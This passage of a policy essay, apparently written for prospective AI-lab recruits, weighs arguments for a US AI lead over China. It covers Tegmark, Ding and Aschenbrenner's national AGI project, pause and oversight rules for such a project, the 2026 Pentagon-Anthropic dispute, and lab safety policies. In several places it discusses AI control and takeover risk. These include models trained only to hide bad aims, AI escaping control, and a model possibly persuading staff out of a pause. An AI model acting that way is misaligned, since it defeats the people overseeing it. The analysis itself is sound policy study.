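The last two rows can both be true because a lead can keep growing. If the rival takes longer than the leader to make the same progress, the lead grows whenever the leader works at full speed, and the leader can give up some of that growth without losing ground.

Some invented numbers show how much this would demand. Suppose the lead is six months in mid-2026 and Anthropic wants it to be eighteen months by mid-2028. If American companies work at full speed throughout, China must need 1.5 months for every month of American progress:

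6 + (24 × 1.5) − 24 = 18

Now suppose the Americans stop for six of those 24 months to do safety work. They make only 18 months of progress, so to finish with the same lead they need China to take two months for each one:

6 + (18 × 2) − 24 = 18

The controls have to slow China to half of America's speed instead of two-thirds, which is much harder but not absurd. A lead can grow even while the leader uses up part of it, if the controls work well enough.

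On the most charitable reading, the two texts describe different halves of one plan. Anthropic wrote *2028* for officials who decide where chips go, so it explained how to get a lead and mostly left out how to use it. Its warning that close competition discourages caution would have little point unless a larger lead allowed more caution. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for independent experts to test the most capable models, for that testing to be compulsory, and for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. Anthropic also wrote that month that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing. Perhaps the 12 to 24 months are the lead that would remain after a period of caution.

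This reading is possible, but it requires adding a good deal to what Anthropic wrote. Amodei's plan in April 2025 was to have a careful period before anyone built truly powerful AI. In Anthropic's good scenario, powerful AI is already running across major industries by 2028, so that period should be over by then, but the scenario doesn't include one. It does say that the lead gives democracies breathing room, but only to set rules and norms for AI.

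Using the lead to take more care also conflicts with the reasons for wanting it. Nearly everything that Anthropic wants from the lead in *2028* works better if the lead is bigger. An America that is 24 months ahead can deter more, negotiate from a stronger position, and offer its allies more than one that is 12 months ahead, so every month it spends on care reduces these advantages. Anthropic also expects leads to compound, because more compute produces better algorithms and better models help to build their successors. Officials who believe this will always have a respectable reason to wait another year before using any of the lead for care.

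The two texts are consistent, but they do not amount to a commitment. Amodei's six months out of two years was only an example, and neither he in January nor Anthropic in May said how much of a lead to use or what event would trigger its use. A recruit who joins for the sake of the buffer is relying on a hope that Amodei has expressed several times but that is not yet a policy.

### Tegmark's objection: nobody wins

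Using the lead for safety work only helps if the extra time is enough to make powerful AI controllable. Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that it won't be, because he expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He therefore calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

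One reason he gave for this expectation is that most alignment work on language models had trained them not to say bad things, which is different from making them not want bad things. He compared this training to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also predicted that the first AGI would combine a language model with memory, software tools and other components, and called research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. A third reason was that the leading companies spent much less on control than on making their models more capable.

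Tegmark argues that the strategy would also make the danger worse, because a Western attempt to win virtually guarantees that China will race too, and both sides will then cut corners. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that it will not happen to them.

On the technical part, Amodei thinks pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, AI models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing a single goal, and training can select among these motives. He still considers misalignment a real risk that could arise in many strange ways, but not an inevitable or even probable one. To someone who agrees with him, a few extra years could be very valuable. He also argues that refusing to race would not stop authoritarian states, because AI is too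 valuable to them and nobody has a way to enforce a ban.

Tegmark thinks this requires little trust between countries. He wants each government to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as governments already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with particular goals, but could not deploy AGI until they had shown that they could control it. China would adopt such rules for the same reason as America, since neither government wants its own companies to build something that overthrows it. The two could then put pressure on everyone else. This appeal to self-interest fails if the Chinese leadership does not believe in the danger.

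Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position. In June 2026 he too used aviation as an example of how to regulate AI. Under the rules he describes, independent experts test a model and the government can then block its release. But Tegmark wants companies to provide a numerical guarantee of safety, like the failure rates that regulators require for jet engines, and he wants the rules to cover development as well. Covering development matters because a company can train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without ever releasing it.

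Their deepest disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei's buffer lasts a few years at most, while Tegmark says waiting another couple of decades for beneficial AGI would be worth it. Export controls might provide enough time to solve the control problem if that takes three years, but not if it takes twenty, because Amodei himself expects China to catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. Only an agreement could provide twenty years. A recruit who shares Tegmark's estimate should therefore reject the entente strategy even if the Chinese government is as dangerous as Amodei believes.

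### Ding's objection: there is more time than Anthropic thinks

Ding objects to the strategy because he doubts that AI will change the balance of power so soon, not on the grounds that AI is too dangerous to race for.

Anthropic's case for urgency relies on the claim that the next two years will settle the competition. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei warned of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now says 2028. He says people have predicted AGI within two years for as long as he has worked in AI governance. If AI needs a decade or more to affect national power, export controls bring smaller benefits, and their drawbacks have time to build up. China may develop its own high-end chips sooner, and manufacturers may rearrange their supply chains so that future controls don't apply to them.

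This complaint about Anthropic's confidence is fair, but Amodei's forecasts were looser than Ding suggests. In February 2025 Amodei placed the critical period in 2026, 2027 "or at the latest, 2030", a range that includes a forecast of 2028. AI has also taken on much more of Anthropic's research during 2026. That makes the joke about AGI always being two years away less reassuring, though it doesn't prove Anthropic's date right.

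Ding's better argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. He studied more than ten earlier technologies of similarly broad use and found that they spread slowly, whereas Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. Ding also doubts that China would be quicker than America. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies.

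A reader who admired Ding's book on the subject commented under his article that Ding does not take seriously the possibility of enormous improvements in AI within a short time. The reader meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, whereas electricity could not improve itself in this way.

Ding mentions this possibility and answers it with an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing its working environment and checking its results. Ding argues that if three engineers had to adjust this much, a whole economy or army will have to adjust far more.

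He is probably right about whole economies and armies. An air force cannot retrain its pilots, rewrite its doctrine and replace its aircraft in a few weeks, however good its software is. But in the example, a small team also reorganised its work quickly, and some important uses of AI need only a small team. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use such a model just as quickly. Ding replies that the same episode showed that many of the browser makers' systems were already fairly well protected, and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders.

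Slow diffusion matters least in AI research itself, because the company that builds a model can use it the same day. An American lead in models could therefore grow very fast while the rest of the economy was still learning to use last year's version. Ding's evidence gives a recruit good reason to doubt that such a lead would quickly become military dominance, but it is much weaker evidence that the lead will stay small or that there will be plenty of time to make the models safe.

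### Only two futures?

Ding also objects that Anthropic offers its readers a choice between democratic AI under American leadership and authoritarian AI everywhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered a similar choice in the Washington Post in July 2024, three months before Amodei proposed his entente. Altman asked whether America and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench their power, and wrote, "There is no third option." AllSides' *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024) includes the article's opening.

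In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and asked for a plan that would let American AI "built on democratic principles" prevail. Its argument leaves less room for caution than Amodei's. Amodei wants governments to use the lead to regulate AI companies, whereas OpenAI, in announcing its proposals, called for protecting freedom from both autocratic powers and layers of laws and bureaucracy.

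Ding thinks this is a false choice, because China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world. He compares the fear that it would spread repression to the old American belief that the internet would make countries democratic. He thinks both give technology too much credit for political change. The internet did not make China, Russia or Iran democratic, and Chinese AI may not turn countries into dictatorships unless they were already heading that way. He also doesn't see American and Chinese AI as separate national systems. For example, the American company Perplexity has let its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot.

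In Anthropic's defence, it calls its scenarios hypothetical and says they illustrate how policy could matter. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also worries about a world divided into rival blocs that cannot conquer one another, in which each authoritarian government uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. This answers part of Ding's objection, since AI could make existing dictatorships permanent without creating new ones. But it also weakens the case for a race, because an American lead would not by itself free people in China from a government whose AI was good enough to watch them all.

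For a recruit, the main problem with *2028* is that it leaves out some possible futures. Neither scenario includes people losing control of an American model, although Anthropic considers that a serious risk. The paper also omits a future in which China falls far behind and American companies keep hurrying because by then they mainly fear one another.

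## A US government AGI project, and who would control it

Merging the American AI companies would stop them from rushing for fear of one another, and Aschenbrenner expects the US government to merge them. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He offers this mainly as a forecast, and says he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry. But he also calls the project the only sane option, and ends by telling researchers that they will have a duty to serve if they are asked to join.

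### Why he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Whoever controls it would then control the strongest military force in the world, and he does not want that to be an AI lab's chief executive. A chief executive with superintelligence might overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's help because AI would already be doing most of their work. He trusts the state more because courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. He says the special governance arrangements of AI labs failed their first test.

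He also thinks a private company could not keep superintelligence secret. A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. He thinks that if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority, only the American intelligence agencies could help a lab keep them safe. He considers this reason sufficient by itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for setting up and securing such a project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

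His argument about safety is weaker. A single project could decide on its own to slow down, whereas competing labs would all have to agree, and he thinks this would let the project use a lead for safety work. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and fits a decade of progress into a year or less. He imagines officials who cannot tell whether their latest model is safe. They want to delay the next training run by three months, but then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

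Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government would handle AGI competently. He gives good reasons to think startups would handle it badly, but very little evidence that officials would do better.

### How the companies would be drawn in

Aschenbrenner compares the political change he expects to the spring of 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. He expects each new generation of AI to alarm Washington more, until something frightening happens, such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or investigators discovering Chinese spies throughout the labs. Officials would then start asking whether America needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

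He imagines the labs, the cloud computing companies and the government forming a joint venture through defence contracts, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not have to nationalise any company. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period was over, the companies could go back to developing civilian products privately.

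*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a possible legal route to such a project. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. The government could take so much of the country's computing power for its own project that it would in effect stop anyone else from training frontier models, even if the government owned no labs. People disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

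Aschenbrenner wants two sets of allies. One set, the close partners, would help build superintelligence and would include Britain (where Google DeepMind is based), Japan and South Korea (which matter for chips), and the main NATO countries. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against others without each other's consent.

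He would have America make a broader offer to other countries, including non-democracies. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would agree not to build their own and would accept safety commitments and limits on uses with military value. America would enforce these terms if necessary, as part of a nonproliferation regime.

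Aschenbrenner's offer is easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's, since it does not require other governments to give up repression at home. But a country that accepted it would have to trust America a great deal, because America's promise would be its only protection from a weapon that, by Aschenbrenner's own account, it could not resist.

### How his forecasts have done

Because Aschenbrenner gave dates, readers can already check some of his forecasts.

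| Forecast made in June 2024 | When he expected it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Held |
| AI agents begin to automate software engineering widely | 2027 or 2028 | Early at the leading companies |
| American labs leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | Between June 2025 and June 2026 | Unproven |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due |
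| The intelligence explosion is under way | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |

The technical forecasts have done well. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed PhD-level experts on advanced science questions, and today's models are much stronger. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Aschenbrenner also called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which now sounds much less eccentric.

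The forecast about leaks in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) is hard to judge because successful espionage usually stays secret. American companies complain about distillation, but that doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because distillation doesn't require stealing secrets. China's models are still months behind, which is some evidence against a decisive theft. But China might also be behind if it had stolen everything and lacked the chips to use it.

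Aschenbrenner's political forecasts were always less secure. In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Leicht doubts that the government would respond decisively at the right moment, and points out that AI labs will adapt to predictions like his. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that most military technologies have not developed as the atomic bomb did. On this view, the important question is whether America can stop China from reproducing some hard step. If that step is making advanced chips, Washington might get most of what it wants from export controls, without having to run a lab.

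### What the government has set up so far

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be, as Katzke and Futerman quote it, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, they wrote that the idea had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. The dominant view in Washington was that America should stay ahead of China in technology generally, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

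On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a task force and not a project to build AGI. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

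The government has also taken more control over models that private companies have built. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports two steps in June 2026. A presidential memo barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. The government also ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight.

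Both measures fit Aschenbrenner's broader prediction that the national security state would get involved, but neither is a project to build AGI, and the companies remain separate and still compete. A recruit who joins an American lab to serve a national project is relying on a forecast that there will be one, and for now will be working for a company.

### Would a national project defeat its own purpose?

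Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate a national project, also make it extremely dangerous. If Beijing believes an American project will soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a limited nuclear strike, and hope that Washington would not risk full nuclear war in reply.

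America might escape this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and America would have no reason to race either. America might try to keep the project secret, but the data centres, electricity use and disappearing researchers would probably give it away. China might also leave the project alone if it thought it could win. That would require a very close race, which would leave America no time to spare for safety.

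This argument gives reason to doubt that a large lead is safe. It implies that the further China falls behind, the less hope it has of winning and the more reason it has to attack.

If Chinese spies can steal the project's research, American spending helps China keep up. China may have to choose between accepting defeat and using force if they cannot. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in one attack. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also considers whether a single project would provoke larger and earlier attacks than several would. A single project would, however, face fewer competitors and so have less reason to neglect safety.

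Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly came into direct military conflict. A race could also make an existing dispute worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the example of a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, which would be more likely to turn into war during a race.

The argument works best against people who, like Aschenbrenner, are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. Chinese leaders are likely to be much less sure. Attacking American data centres would be a terrible gamble for a government that thought it might catch up later, or that expected its nuclear weapons to keep working. Katzke and Futerman say that Chinese policy is hard to predict. They have found a serious risk of war, but have not shown that war is the likely result.

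They also give an example that shows why a government and a recruit can accept the same odds but disagree about what to do. Suppose the US government is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead and then either lose control of it or dominate America. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

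A recruit who thinks extinction is far worse than Chinese domination needs to know how much of that 20% comes from a Chinese system escaping control. If China would keep control in three cases out of four, the chance of escape would be 5%, compared with 10% if America built the system. The project would then make the American state safer but double the risk that the recruit fears most.

### Rules for a project that might have to stop

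Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government AGI project less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. The most important recommendation is that the project's leaders keep the option of giving up the goal of building AGI quickly. Nobody yet knows how to make a full case that a system much more advanced than today's is safe, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes the project will probably have to pause.

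Under the proposed rules, anyone on the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could have a training run stopped by telling one designated official. That official would have no contact with the model, so it could not talk them out of acting. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the pause to the project's auditors and risk monitors. If these reviewers found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to continue, although the president could also order a halt.

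A staff member might abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

The board would also have to approve each major step in advance:

- starting to train a new model
- moving from the main training run to later training
- using the model inside the project
- giving it access to more systems, data or computing power

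At each of these points the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for a particular use. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

The board would consist mainly of civilian experts and get its powers from an act of Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to have stronger powers than the existing Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, including the power to make binding decisions. The existing board can inspect nuclear weapons sites and require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but the department can reject them.

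A researcher who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally experts in the problem from outside the researcher's chain of command, would try to resolve the complaint. The researcher could stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and could appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. The law now protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether it exists. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

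These rules would give a junior researcher unusual power. Promises to pause would also be easier to keep in a state project, because no American competitor could overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in 2025, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

But the board would judge only whether a system was technically safe and would have no say over how the government used it. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the danger of concentrated power for others to address. Fear of China could also influence how much risk the board accepted. And Congress would have to create this independent board just when Aschenbrenner expects Washington to be on a war footing.

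### What a recruit gives up

Recruits give up a good deal of control over their work in both a state project and a company, but how much they give up, and to whom, differs.

| | State project | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Secret work at a secure site | The employer decides what to publish |
| Choice of uses | The government decides | The employer can refuse some uses, but may pay for it |
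| Leaving | Close monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave" | Staff can resign and join a competitor |

The difference in publication between a government project and a company is smaller than it looks. Aschenbrenner observes in his chapter that companies had already stopped publishing their most important methods by 2024. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, this was because he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak. Someone who shares classified research can go to prison rather than just lose their job.

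Most recruits don't decide how their work is used, even at a company, but they can choose an employer whose limits on its use they accept, and move if those limits change. A national project would take away that choice by absorbing the other employers. Anyone who left would probably have to leave frontier AI altogether, so staff could no longer pressure managers by threatening to join a competitor.

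A state project could offer better legal protection for dissent if Congress adopted rules like those Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, but recruits can't count on that yet. If Aschenbrenner is right about how the project will begin, many of its first staff will be people who took jobs at private companies that later merged into it. People considering those jobs today therefore have reason to ask whether they would also be willing to work for the government.

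### Can the democratic side be trusted?

Amodei wants democracies to win, but he fears their misuse of AI more than anyone's except the Chinese Communist Party's. These views are consistent because a person can prefer the second most dangerous owner to the most dangerous one. But they also mean that the value of a democratic victory depends on the limits on the winning government.

Aschenbrenner thinks those limits will hold, but his argument against chief executives also applies to presidents. If a chief executive could seize power without the staff because AI had automated their work, a president could do the same once AI had automated the army, since there might be no generals left to refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. They doubt that a project working fast,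 in secret and without public input would produce such a system.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a related question, whether the maker of an AI model may restrict how the armed forces use it. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

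Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He also said the department had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He called these threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger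 to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

Hegseth formally made the supply chain determination on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that the label affected customers only when they used Claude directly in work for the department, and that Anthropic would go to court.

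Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation illegal and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She wrote that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real reason to expect sabotage.

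On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

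The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling completely validated the Pentagon's position. Anthropic disagreed, and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can choose and remove the government, which they can't do with Amodei. An army also cannot depend on a supplier that might change a model during a war. Anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's objection to chief executives commanding superintelligence should give this argument weight.

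Even so, "any lawful use" gives citizens limited protection, because legislators wrote most of the relevant laws before AI could read and summarise everyone's messages. It also leaves no room for the override that Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would need. The majority treated the possibility of Claude refusing an order as a security risk, whereas Katzke and Futerman think the ability to refuse may prevent a coup.

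Lin's ruling is more troubling for a recruit. If she is right, an elected government used its security powers to punish an AI company for criticising it, while the technology was still far from superintelligence. Other democracies may not protect companies any better. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

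The dispute is also some evidence in favour of democracies. Anthropic criticised its government in public, took it to court and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to be able to do the same to the Communist Party. This difference is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

But those protections work slowly. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The Pentagon had said it would deal only with companies that accepted any lawful use, so Anthropic's refusal may have changed the supplier without preventing either of the uses it objected to. Nine months after the designation, the dispute over it is still before the courts, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to fit a decade of progress into about a year.

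## Getting one's own company there first

There is no national project yet, so anyone who takes a job in frontier AI works for a company. The companies have their own version of the democratic-lead argument, which is that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so careful people should be among those who build it.

Some people conclude only that a careful company has to stay near the front, where it can study the most capable models and influence how others behave. The camp Tegmark describes goes further and wants its own company to be first. A recruit has reason to ask an employer which goal it has, because a company that only needs to stay near the front can release a model a month late, and one that has to be first often can't.

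### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and saw Google as their rival. In May of that year, Altman told Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman did not mention China in the email, which later came out in a lawsuit between the two men.

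OpenAI made this a principle in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it must be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied leaving because OpenAI had made a deal with Microsoft or sold its models. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and set an example that competitors will want to copy.

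Anthropic now makes the case in more defensive terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

This reasoning is a problem because anyone can use it, and every founder who thinks the existing companies are too careless adds another company to the race. OpenAI's founders used it against Google, and Anthropic's founders then decided that OpenAI was not the right place to carry out their own plan. Musk helped found OpenAI. Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* mentions that he backed a call in 2023 to halt AI development for six months and now owns a competing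 lab, xAI.

Carlsmith faces this problem in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He counts Anthropic's contribution to the race as a real harm, but he feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing otherwise. Some might be making OpenAI more careful or working for regulators. He is right about that, but nobody can make the comparison with much confidence.

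### Which rival is the recruit racing?

Most of the leading AI labs are in the United States. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and they would be just as close if every Chinese developer shut down tomorrow. Evidence that China is far behind therefore does not weaken the argument for getting one's own company there first.

A recruit can easily join a lab to beat one rival and end up racing another. Suppose a researcher joins Anthropic because she fears that the Chinese Communist Party will get powerful AI first. A year later, OpenAI announces that its next model will come out on Tuesday, and her manager asks whether her team could finish its safety tests in one week instead of three. She agrees because she believes in winning the race. But if China is nine months behind, saving two weeks mainly helps Anthropic compete with OpenAI, and she never decided that OpenAI was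 dangerous enough to justify hurrying.

She might not notice the change because people use the same words for both contests. "The frontier", "falling behind" and "a less careful actor" can refer to Beijing or to a company across town. Anthropic names China as the rival in *2028*, but its scaling policy refers to "competitors" and "other frontier AI developers" without singling out any country.

The two rivals call for different responses. People fear a Chinese victory mainly because of what the Chinese government would do with an AI that obeyed it. They fear an OpenAI victory mainly because OpenAI might be careless, since both companies operate under the same courts and elections. (A chief executive could still try to seize power, as Aschenbrenner warns, but that could happen at either company.)

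We can reuse Carlsmith's invented chances of extinction, which are 50% if our side rushes and comes first, 60% if a rushing competitor does, and 10% if nobody rushes. We can value a world in which our company wins at 100 and a slightly worse one, in which the other American company wins, at 90. If neither rushes, we value the result at 95, halfway between the two.

- Neither company rushes: 0.9 × 95 = 85.5
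- The other company rushes and we beat it: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- The other company rushes and we hold back: 0.4 × 90 = 36

If the other company is going to rush anyway, one's own company does better by rushing too, so the argument still holds between companies. But both companies would gain far more from restraint than either could gain by winning, and, as Amodei told ChinaTalk, an ordinary law could impose that restraint on American companies. A researcher whose real rival is OpenAI should therefore care much more about getting rules that bind every American company than about Anthropic going faster.

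Anthropic's defenders can reply that Congress has not passed such a law, and that somebody careful has to be near the front until it does. That is a reasonable second-best position, but it commits the company to pressing for the law and to saying when it would slow down without one.

### What the companies have promised in writing

The best-known promise is in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development will become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

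This is a remarkable promise for a company, and it follows naturally from the argument for founding one. If the purpose is to have careful people build AGI, it should not matter which careful people do it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

However, OpenAI judges whether the other project is careful, aligned and close enough. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so by its forecast the two-year condition may already be met. But OpenAI would have to accept that forecast and also agree that Anthropic was ahead and roughly shared OpenAI's values, and competitors rarely think that well of each other.

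OpenAI also seems less attached to the idea than it was. In April 2026 it published new principles, which Euronews (2026) compared with the Charter. OpenAI now writes that society needs to contend with each new level of AI capability as it arrives, and Altman emphasizes making AI widely available. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new principles don't mention stepping aside for another project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact, so the company has not openly withdrawn the promise.

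OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must add strong safeguards before releasing it. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

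This permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards regardless of who is ahead. The levels are also fixed, so a competitor that is far behind will still reach them eventually. A Chinese company nine months behind OpenAI could, in nine months, release a model as dangerous as OpenAI's are today. If that model had poor safeguards, OpenAI could then consider lowering its own.

OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached that level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while some work on the model continued under stricter controls. It gave safety as its reason, mentioned neither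 a rival nor a lead, and said it would revise the framework.

### The one promise that depends on a lead

Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were well short of a danger threshold or the company had put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

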